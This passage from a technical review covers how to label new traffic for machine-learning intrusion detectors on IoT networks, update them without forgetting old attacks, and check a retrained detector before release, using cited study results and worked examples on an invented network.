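The choice of flows for the 2018 dataset is more informative than these scores. The next table compares two selection methods with the number of flows that a random sample of 800 would contain on average. Gupta and colleagues did not test random sampling, so the third column is calculated from the second.

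| Class | Flows in the 2018 data | Expected in a random 800 | Picked for uncertainty | Picked by NetGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 23,494 | 188 | 63 | 249 |
| GoldenEye flood | 6,850 | 55 | 578 | 30 |
| Bot | 9,682 | 78 | 0 | 19 |
| FTP password guessing | 9,329 | 75 | 0 | 15 |
| Infiltration | 9,140 | 73 | 21 | 153 |
| Web attack | 151 | 1 | 36 | 26 |

Selection by uncertainty used 72% of its labels on one kind of flood. It selected no bot traffic, because the model misclassified it with high confidence. Random sampling would have found more bots and more password guessing than either method. Web attacks, which made up 0.15% of the data, were the only category where both methods found far more examples than random sampling would have.

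### Why rare attacks are different

A random sample works well when the new behaviour is common. If a behaviour makes up a share s of the traffic, a sample of n flows contains at least one example with probability

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

If an update changes the traffic of a smart speaker that produces 5% of a network's flows, a random weekly sample of 32 flows has an 81% chance of including the new behaviour in the first week. The same weekly sampling would include a malicious flow only about once every six years if there were ten malicious flows for every 100,000 benign ones (0.01%).

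Alarms are a much richer source of attacks. On the invented network, a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% raises 109 alarms a day, nine of them real. Labelling 40 of these at random finds 3.3 attacks a day on average. But alarms include only the attacks that the detector notices, so the ones it misses never enter the training data, just as the Nest Mini flows that looked like a HomePod's went unflagged.

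No experiment on IoT attacks has compared random and selective labelling at the same budget. The closest evidence comes from malware files. In *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026) updated random forests on two streams of files. One in ten of the Android apps was malicious, compared with about half of the Windows files. The table shows the average F1 at a false-positive rate of 1%. BADGE picks flows, or here files, that are both informative and different from one another.

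| Files labelled | Android, 1% | Android, 10% | Windows, 1% | Windows, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.781 | 0.781 | 0.663 | 0.663 |
| Random | 0.780 | 0.814 | 0.767 | 0.865 |
| Lowest confidence | 0.785 | 0.837 | 0.690 | 0.896 |
| BADGE | 0.801 | 0.844 | 0.783 | 0.903 |

On the Android data, with 1% of files labelled, random sampling was no better than doing nothing, while BADGE gained two points. On the Windows data, random sampling gained ten points and clearly beat choosing the lowest-confidence files. This fits the idea that selection matters more when malicious examples are rare, although the datasets also differ in many other ways.

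The better method also depended on the labelling budget. On the Windows data, random sampling beat lowest confidence with 2% of the files labelled but lost to it with 5%. When labels are few, a selection rule can use most of them on one odd group of files. Minnei and colleagues warn that retraining on such an unrepresentative batch can leave a model worse than no retraining would. Even a malware share of one file in ten is far higher than the share of attacks on a real network, so the results are weak evidence about traffic in which attacks make up 0.01% of flows.

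### Dividing the budget

An operator of an intrusion detector needs labels both from parts of the data where the model has been making errors and from parts that nobody has checked recently. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) describes a simple way to divide M labels between them, with (1 − ε)M going to the parts with errors and εM to the parts not recently checked.

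On the invented network, a team with 80 labels a day could divide them as follows:

- 40 random flows, with at least one a week from every device. These show how benign traffic is changing.
- 25 alarms, which supply examples of the attacks that the detector can catch.
- 15 flows that the detector called benign but that are unusual for the device that sent them. These are the best chance of finding attacks that it missed.

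The proportions are a starting point, and no experiment has tested them on IoT traffic. If the team finds a new firmware version in the random flows, it can shift labelling effort to the affected devices for a week or two.

The team should record why it chose each flow, because only the randomly chosen ones give a fair estimate of the error rate. If 24 of 25 labelled alarms are harmless, precision is about 4%, but the false-positive rate and the number of missed attacks remain unknown. A month's sample of 1,200 random flows would include about 12 false alarms if the false-positive rate were 1%, which is enough to notice a large rise in that rate.

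Grouping similar flows lets analysts label more traffic with the same labelling budget. For example, the 4,800 false alarms a day caused by the TLS update on 100 smart plugs need only one investigation. Once an analyst has confirmed the update, they can check a few flows from several plugs, in case one is infected and its traffic has ended up in the same group, and then label the whole group.

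## Updating the detector and checking the replacement

Once analysts have labelled some new traffic, the operator has to choose how the model will learn from it. The updated model can be worse than the old one, so the operator has to compare the two before switching.

### Six ways to update

| Method | What happens at each update | Effect on old attacks | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | Engineers train a new model on all the data they have | Keeps them | The old labels are still right and there is enough storage and computing power |
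| Sliding window | Engineers train a new model on, say, the last 90 days | Loses any attack that has not occurred in the window | Benign traffic changes quickly |
| Incremental update | Training of the existing model continues on the new data | Forgets them unless something protects them | Nobody can store or reprocess the full archive |
| Streaming learner | The model adjusts after every labelled flow | Forgets them when it discards old data | Correct labels arrive quickly |
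| Ensemble | A model trained on new data joins the older ones, and all of them vote | Keeps them while the older members still count | Old behaviour tends to return |
| Alignment | The classifier stays the same, and a second model converts new traffic into the form it expects | Keeps the old rules | New traffic is a shifted version of the old |

Even full retraining can fail if the old data contains labels that are no longer right. Suppose the archive holds 5,000 Telnet sessions, all labelled benign, from when a camera vendor's technicians still logged in that way. Since the vendor retired the service, analysts have found 20 intrusions with the same features. A decision tree trained on everything would put all 5,020 sessions in one leaf and label them benign. Engineers need to remove or relabel the old sessions, because new intrusions will take years to outnumber them.

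Old data can also make a detector worse even when the labels are correct. Schraven and colleagues trained their neural network on several mixtures of backbone traffic and tested each version on traffic from January 2021. Adding 2016 data to 2011 data raised accuracy slightly but lowered AUC. Training on a mix of older and 2021 traffic gave marginally better results than training on 2021 traffic alone, but training on all three years gave worse results. Training length may explain part of the difference, because the combined models always ran for 50 rounds while the single-year models could stop early.

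A sliding window, by contrast, can discard examples of attacks that are still in use. If a password-guessing attack was last recorded in January, a 90-day window will contain no examples of it by May, although old malware can stay active for years. A reasonable compromise is to take benign traffic from a recent window and keep attack examples permanently, since firmware updates make old benign traffic misleading long before old attacks become harmless.

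### Why an updated model forgets

A neural network uses the same weights for every class. If it continues training on new examples alone, the weights change to fit those examples with no penalty for errors on old attacks, and the network can lose its ability to detect them, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. An ordinary random forest can't continue training and has to be retrained from scratch, so it loses only what engineers leave out of the next training set.

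*Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) groups the remedies into three families:

- Regularisation penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier attacks.
- Replay stores a small sample of old examples and mixes them into the new training data.
- Architectural methods add new weights for each new task. They are hard to use where every verdict has to be fast.

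Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is a well-known form of regularisation. It minimises

L_new(θ) + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where L_new is the error on the new data, θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its value before the update, Fᵢ is its importance to the earlier data and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, moving a weight of importance 10 by one unit costs 5, while moving a weight of importance 0.1 by the same amount costs 0.05. The update therefore mostly changes the weights that the old attacks did not need.

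Banerjee, Bergqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Catastrophic Forgetting in IoT Intrusion Detection Systems*, compared five such methods for attack detection. They simulated low-power sensor networks and attacked the protocol the sensors use to route messages. Four attacks, three ways of carrying out each and four network sizes gave 48 situations, which the model learned one after another in four different orders. Its input was the average and standard deviation, each minute, of seven routing counters from every node.

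The average F1 in the table covers the four attacks after the last update. "Lost on earlier situations" is the average fall in score since the model first learned each one, and "gained on new ones" is the average rise when it trained on a new situation. The ranges cover the four orders.

| Method | Average F1 | Lost on earlier situations | Gained on new ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 0.54 | 0.31–0.38 | 0.13–0.40 |
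| Replay of stored examples | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.31–0.32 |
| EWC | 0.61 | 0.15–0.28 | 0.08–0.19 |
| Synaptic intelligence (a cheaper form of regularisation) | 0.59 | 0.06–0.09 | 0.03–0.06 |
| Learning without forgetting (imitating the old model's outputs) | 0.50 | 0.10–0.26 | 0.07–0.14 |
| Replay of artificial examples | 0.52 | 0.28–0.35 | 0.13–0.38 |

Synaptic intelligence forgot the least, mainly because it had learned little to begin with. Its final F1 was only 0.05 above that of a model with no protection against forgetting. Replaying stored examples worked clearly better, but training took about 1.3 to 1.8 times as long as training on new data alone. Even with replay, F1 was below 0.65 on two of the four attacks. Banerjee and colleagues ran everything in simulation and did not measure memory or energy use on real devices.

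Replay can also reduce what a model gains from retraining if the old traffic does not return. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion*, retrained detectors on half old and half new data while the test traffic gradually changed into the new kind. On UNSW-NB15, these detectors gained 2.0 points over a model left unchanged, compared with 4.1 points for detectors trained on current traffic alone. The test never returned to the old traffic, so it could show only the drawbacks of replay.

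### Updating without pooling the traffic

Federated learning lets several households or hospitals share a detector without sharing their traffic. Each site trains a copy of the model on its own flows and sends only the weights to a server, which averages them, giving sites with more data more influence.

Ur Rehman, Bahsi and Kalakoti (2026), in *Incremental Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection in IoT Networks*, combined this with incremental updates. They used CICIoMT2024, an attack dataset from 40 medical IoT devices, 15 of them simulated, and divided it among five sites. In the test that separated attacks from benign traffic, the model first learned attacks on MQTT, a messaging protocol for IoT devices. Denial of service, distributed denial of service, reconnaissance and spoofing followed in later periods. From period 2 on, they tested each model on a period's traffic before training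 it on that traffic. Periods 5 and 6 contained every attack family.

| Training data at each update | Accuracy, period 2 | Average accuracy, periods 3–6 | Accuracy, period 6 | Total training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after period 1 | 68.9% | 63.5% | 63.8% | 95 s |
| New family and benign traffic only | 68.9% | 79.4% | 45.9% | 280 s |
| New family and 100 stored flows of each earlier type | 68.6% | 96.3% | 96.8% | 256 s |
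| New family and 1,000 stored flows of each earlier type | 67.5% | 97.6% | 97.3% | 340 s |
| New family and one attack type from every other family | 84.8% | 98.3% | 97.5% | 481 s |
| New data from all families so far | 67.7% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 689 s |

The second row shows forgetting. The model trained only on new data reached 96.6% accuracy in period 5. After it learned spoofing, its accuracy on the same families fell to 45.9%, lower than if it had stopped learning after the first period. A hundred stored flows of each earlier type prevented most of this loss. Averaging the weights of successive models did not, leaving accuracy in period 6 between 56% and 59%.

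The fifth method scored higher in period 2 because it had an unfair advantage. It always trained on one attack type from every family, including families that had not yet appeared, so its training data already included a denial-of-service attack when the other methods first encountered one. In later periods, it did no better than training on all the families that had appeared so far. Stored examples can prevent forgetting, but they don't help a detector recognise previously unseen attacks.

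Identifying the attack family was much harder. In period 6, a model trained on all families so far assigned 71.4% of flows to the correct one of six classes. Accuracy was 68.6% for the model with 1,000 stored flows per type, 59.1% for the one with 100, and 9.1% for the one trained only on new data. Operators who need the family name should therefore keep a larger store than those who only need an alarm.

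The researchers staged the drift by adding attacks and gave every site the same mixture of traffic, which makes averaging easier than it would be across real homes. They also report accuracy but not the false-alarm rate, so the study does not show how many benign flows an updated model would flag.

### Learning from one flow at a time

A streaming learner updates itself continuously and needs no archive. A Hoeffding tree, for example, adds a split only when it has seen enough flows to be confident in the choice. It compares the two best features by information gain, which measures how much a split reduces uncertainty about the label. The tree splits when the better feature leads by more than

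ε = √( R² ln(1/δ) / (2n) ),

where n is the number of flows seen, R is the range of the gain (1 for two classes) and δ is the accepted probability of choosing wrongly. If δ is one in ten million, the lead must exceed 0.20 after 200 flows but only 0.04 after 5,000. A Hoeffding adaptive tree also readjusts when the data change. An adaptive random forest combines many trees, gives each its own drift detector and replaces trees that perform badly.

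Carnier and colleagues compared these learners with an ordinary (batch) random forest in October 2025. They built six streams from three IoT attack datasets with MQTT traffic, taking two datasets at a time. Each stream had four phases that alternated between the two datasets, and each phase mixed benign traffic with one attack. The batch forest trained only on the first phase. The streaming learners started untrained and learned each sample's correct label immediately after classifying it. The researchers ran each stream five times.

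| Model | Mean F1 over 30 runs | Standard deviation | Traffic processed per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch random forest, never updated | 0.638 | 0.182 | 4.1 megabits |
| Adaptive random forest | 0.988 | 0.006 | 10.9 megabits |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | 0.909 | 0.074 | 17.0 megabits |
| Naive Bayes (a simple probability model) | 0.832 | 0.074 | 34.2 megabits |

The abstract rounds these results differently, giving the adaptive forest an F1 of 0.990 with a third of the batch forest's computation, while the speeds in the table imply nearer two fifths. It also gives the Hoeffding tree an F1 of 0.910 with a standard deviation of 0.007. The tree's runs ranged from 0.703 to 0.990, so the standard deviation must be 0.074, and the tree is much less dependable than the abstract suggests.

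The batch forest failed only after the researchers mixed datasets, because the traffic within a single IoT dataset varied too little to degrade the forest's performance. The drift in their main test therefore came largely from switching between laboratories, and a detector that stays on one network may not face such abrupt changes.

Labelling is the main obstacle to using streaming learners in practice. The learners received the correct label for every sample in streams of about 13,000 to 20,000. Analysts labelling 80 samples a day would need five to eight months to do the same. Carnier and colleagues therefore describe their streaming scores as an upper bound and the batch score as a lower bound. A batch forest retrained every month would fall between the two bounds, but they did not test one.

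### Ensembles and earlier adaptive systems

In *INSOMNIA* (2021), Andresini, Pendlebury and colleagues tried to shorten the wait for labels in an intrusion detector that updates its model continuously. They selected flows for labelling to speed up the updates, estimated other labels to save work, and tested the system with the TESSERACT rules adapted to network traffic. Estimated labels can accumulate errors, as DroidEvolver's did.

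*ENIDrift* (Wang, 2022) uses an ensemble instead. It builds new member classifiers as blocks of traffic arrive, depending on how stable the data are and how accurate the members are. Training time does not grow with the amount of data. In the most favourable comparison, F1 was 69.78% better than that of earlier systems, and running time fell by 87.6%. Wang also reports that it worked in a field test with late and scarce training data, conditions closer to an operator's than immediate labelling.

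An ensemble stops detecting an attack it once caught only when it drops the members that recognise that attack or gives them too little weight. If the weights depend on recent accuracy, a member that recognises a rare attack can lose its weight during months when that attack does not occur. Operators can prevent this by scoring members on stored attacks as well as recent traffic.

### Moving new traffic to where the old classifier expects it

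Wasswa and Lynar (2025), in *Toward Real-World IoT Security*, proposed a method that trains the attack classifier only once. It has four steps:

1. Train a variational autoencoder, a type of autoencoder that represents each input as a probability distribution, on old traffic. Use it to convert each flow into eight numbers.
2. Link each flow to its three most similar flows and train a graph neural network, which also uses information from linked flows, to separate attacks from benign traffic.
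3. Train another variational autoencoder on new traffic.
4. Train a small alignment network that moves the new flows' numbers to where the old ones lay.

When traffic changes again, the operator updates the encoder and the alignment network but leaves the classifier alone, so it cannot forget. The alignment network minimises the distance

W = √( ‖μ_old − μ_new‖² + ‖σ_old − σ_new‖² ),

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations of the eight numbers.

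In the test, the "old" traffic came from ACI-IoT-2023 and the "new" traffic from another laboratory's IoT attack dataset. Accuracy on the new traffic was 59.82% without alignment and 96.56% with it. The experiment shows that alignment can restore accuracy after a change of network, but it did not test ageing on one network. Wasswa and Lynar also found that a classifier trained on the second dataset was 53.11% accurate on the first, but they do not report whether alignment improved that result.

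The formula compares totals and ignores labels, so a change in the share of attacks could make its result misleading. Suppose a single number describes each flow. Old benign flows lie around 0 and old attacks around 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. Half the old flows are attacks, and the classifier's boundary is at 5. After a change, benign flows lie around 20 and attacks around 30, and only 1% are attacks. Shifting and stretching the new flows can match their mean and standard deviation to those of the old flows, which brings W to zero. But it centres the benign flows at about 4.6 and spreads them so widely that 46% lie above 5 and raise false alarms. Before relying on alignment, an operator should check it on labelled benign traffic with a realistic share of attacks.

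### Models too large for a home gateway

Many of these methods assume a powerful computer. Ur Rehman and colleagues measured their training times on a workstation with a high-end graphics card. Their network has roughly 616,000 weights, which take up about 2.5 megabytes, and storing 1,000 flows of each earlier type would take about 3 megabytes more. A home router could store both, so training time is more likely to be the limit.

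In *The Case for Retraining of ML Models for IoT Device Identification*, Kolcun, Popescu and colleagues (2020) tested updates to device identification models on a Raspberry Pi 4 with 4 gigabytes of memory. The tree models did not fit into memory until the researchers limited the number and depth of the trees. The tree models grew in proportion to the training data, while the neural networks stayed between a few hundred kilobytes and a few megabytes.

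The researchers shortened training by freezing the first layers, keeping their weights fixed and retraining only the rest. With three layers frozen, updating one network for all 43 devices took 25 to 59 seconds, depending on the type of network. Updating a separate network for each device took up to 85 seconds per device, or about an hour for all 43. This matters for detectors like the one in N-BaIoT, which have a model for every device.

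Local data made a large difference. The researchers trained on a week of traffic from idle devices, then tested on traffic from devices in use. The smaller of their two laboratories contained nine of the same devices as the larger.

| Data added to the model | F1 in the larger laboratory | F1 in the smaller laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| One day from the larger laboratory | 0.75 | 0.33 |
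| One day from the smaller laboratory | about 0.27 | 0.73 |

An update from one household may therefore do little for another that owns the same devices, and a single centrally retrained model may not suit every customer. For intrusion detection, it could be workable to train centrally on attacks and locally on benign traffic, although Kolcun and colleagues did not test intrusion detectors.

### Malicious traffic in the training data

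*METANOIA* (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) lists learning malicious behaviour as one of the main problems of incremental updates, alongside forgetting. The system works on records of activity inside computers, not on IoT traffic. It carries suspicion over from one period to the next, so that an update does not automatically treat suspicious behaviour as normal.

Waiting four weeks before training on new traffic gives some protection, because analysts can remove flows from any device that a security agency has linked to a botnet in the meantime. The drawback is that the model's benign training data are always at least four weeks old. An operator can skip the delay for a confirmed firmware update after checking a sample of the updated devices.

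The update method determines how easily an operator can undo the effect of training on an infected device's traffic. With full retraining, the operator deletes the device's flows and trains again. Incremental updates carry the effect of those flows forward in the model's weights, so the operator has to return to the last version from before the infection and repeat the later updates without them. If the infection began ten weeks ago and updates are weekly, the operator needs a version at least ten updates old and all the training data since. Storing a year of weekly versions of a 2.5-megabyte network takes only about 130 megabytes.

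### When the new model is worse than the old one

A drift alarm is a reason to train a new model, but not evidence that the new model is better. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues examined this with scanning attacks from CICIDS2017, UNSW-NB15 and TON_IoT, of which only the last is an IoT dataset. In one test, the traffic did not change and a program proposed replacement models at random times, so any change in score came from the replacement itself.

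The old model's training set had 2,000 benign flows and 2,000 malicious ones. The table shows how always accepting the new model changed balanced accuracy, which here is the mean of recall on attacks and recall on benign flows. The last column comes from a separate set of 30 runs.

| Dataset | Old model's preprocessing, 512 flows per class | Own preprocessing, 512 flows per class | Own preprocessing, 2,000 flows per class |
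|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS2017 | −4.09 points | −1.74 points | +0.19 points |
| UNSW-NB15 | −0.68 points | −0.65 points | −0.02 points |
| TON_IoT | −5.87 points | −0.38 points | −0.01 points |

Preprocessing here means feature scaling and PCA. The new models did worse when they used a scaler fitted to the old model's data, and when they were trained on a quarter as many flows. Without either limitation, replacing the model did no harm on average. When the traffic did change, using 2,000 flows instead of 512 improved balanced accuracy by 0.38 to 1.67 points, mainly by reducing false alarms.

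The researchers also tried accepting a new model only if it did at least as well as the old one on 32 labelled flows, half of them attacks. When the new model had learned from 512 flows per class, this check recovered part of the loss, and a stricter version that rejected ties recovered most of it. With 2,000 flows per class, the check made no difference on average. A sample this small can easily give a misleading result, and in one early configuration 23% of the updates that passed lowered the score on later traffic.

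Checking can also delay replacement. In 13 tests on traffic in its real order, always replacing the model did at least as well as keeping the old one. In one test, a detector trained on Wednesday's traffic from CICIDS2017 had a balanced accuracy of 51.8% on Friday's. Replacing it at every alarm added 35.3 points, compared with 27.6 when each new model first had to pass the check. On UNSW-NB15, where the old model still scored 82.9%, replacing it at every alarm added 8.4 points, and replacing it only after the stricter check added 11.1. These datasets cover days or hours, so the results are weak evidence about models that are years old.

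Careful comparison with a replacement is therefore worthwhile when the old detector still works, but a failed detector should be replaced quickly. The old model's recent loss of accuracy predicted how much a replacement would help, with a correlation of about −0.7 between earlier accuracy and later gain, whereas the size of the drift score did not. The main experiments used a support vector machine, a classifier that separates classes by a boundary with the widest possible margin. It flagged roughly 28 to 31% of benign flows on two datasets under drift, so the sizes of these effects may differ for a detector good enough to use.

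### A release procedure

1. Set aside labelled traffic that is later than the training data of both models, and keep a permanent collection of old attacks that neither model trains on.
2. Give the new model its own preprocessing and about as much training data as the old one had, and choose its alarm threshold on validation data.
3. Run both models on the same later traffic and the same old attacks.
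4. Compare the false-positive rate, and the recall for each attack family, with limits set in advance.
5. Run the new model in parallel with the old one for at least a week, recording its verdicts without raising alarms.
6. Switch over, but keep the old model, its scaler, its threshold and the matching version of the feature program ready for use.

Recall needs to be reported separately for each attack type because overall recall can hide a failure to detect one of them. In the invented network, the TLS update on 100 smart plugs caused about 4,900 false alarms a day. Suppose engineers retrain the detector on the last 90 days of traffic, which contain no scans, then test the old and new models on a week of benign traffic and 1,000 attack flows.

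| Test | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 4.9% | 0.12% |
| Floods caught, of 900 | 864 (96%) | 896 (99.6%) |
| Bot check-ins caught, of 40 | 36 (90%) | 38 (95%) |
| Scans caught, of 60 | 57 (95%) | 24 (40%) |
| All attacks caught, of 1,000 | 957 (95.7%) | 958 (95.8%) |

The new model has a lower false-positive rate and higher total recall, but it misses most scans. The engineers should add stored scans to its training data and repeat the test with different scans. A small random sample of recent flows would not have revealed the problem, because it would rarely contain an attack.

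The limits depend on the size of the network. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues allowed a new model to lose at most one percentage point of recall and add at most half a point to the false-positive rate. On the invented network, half a point would mean 500 more false alarms a day, so its operator needs a much stricter limit.

During the parallel run, analysts need to examine only the flows where the models disagree. Most of these would be the plugs' status messages, which the old model flags and the new one does not, and checking a few of them is enough to judge the whole group. The other flows that only the old model flags need the closest attention, since they would include any attacks that the new model no longer detects. This comparison will not reveal attacks that both models miss.

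The old model can keep running in the background for a few more weeks after the switch, so that the operator can return to it at once if the new model exceeds a limit. Returning to it also brings back the plugs' 4,800 false alarms a day. While the engineers correct the new model, a temporary rule can suppress those alarms for messages of the new size that the plugs send to the vendor's servers.
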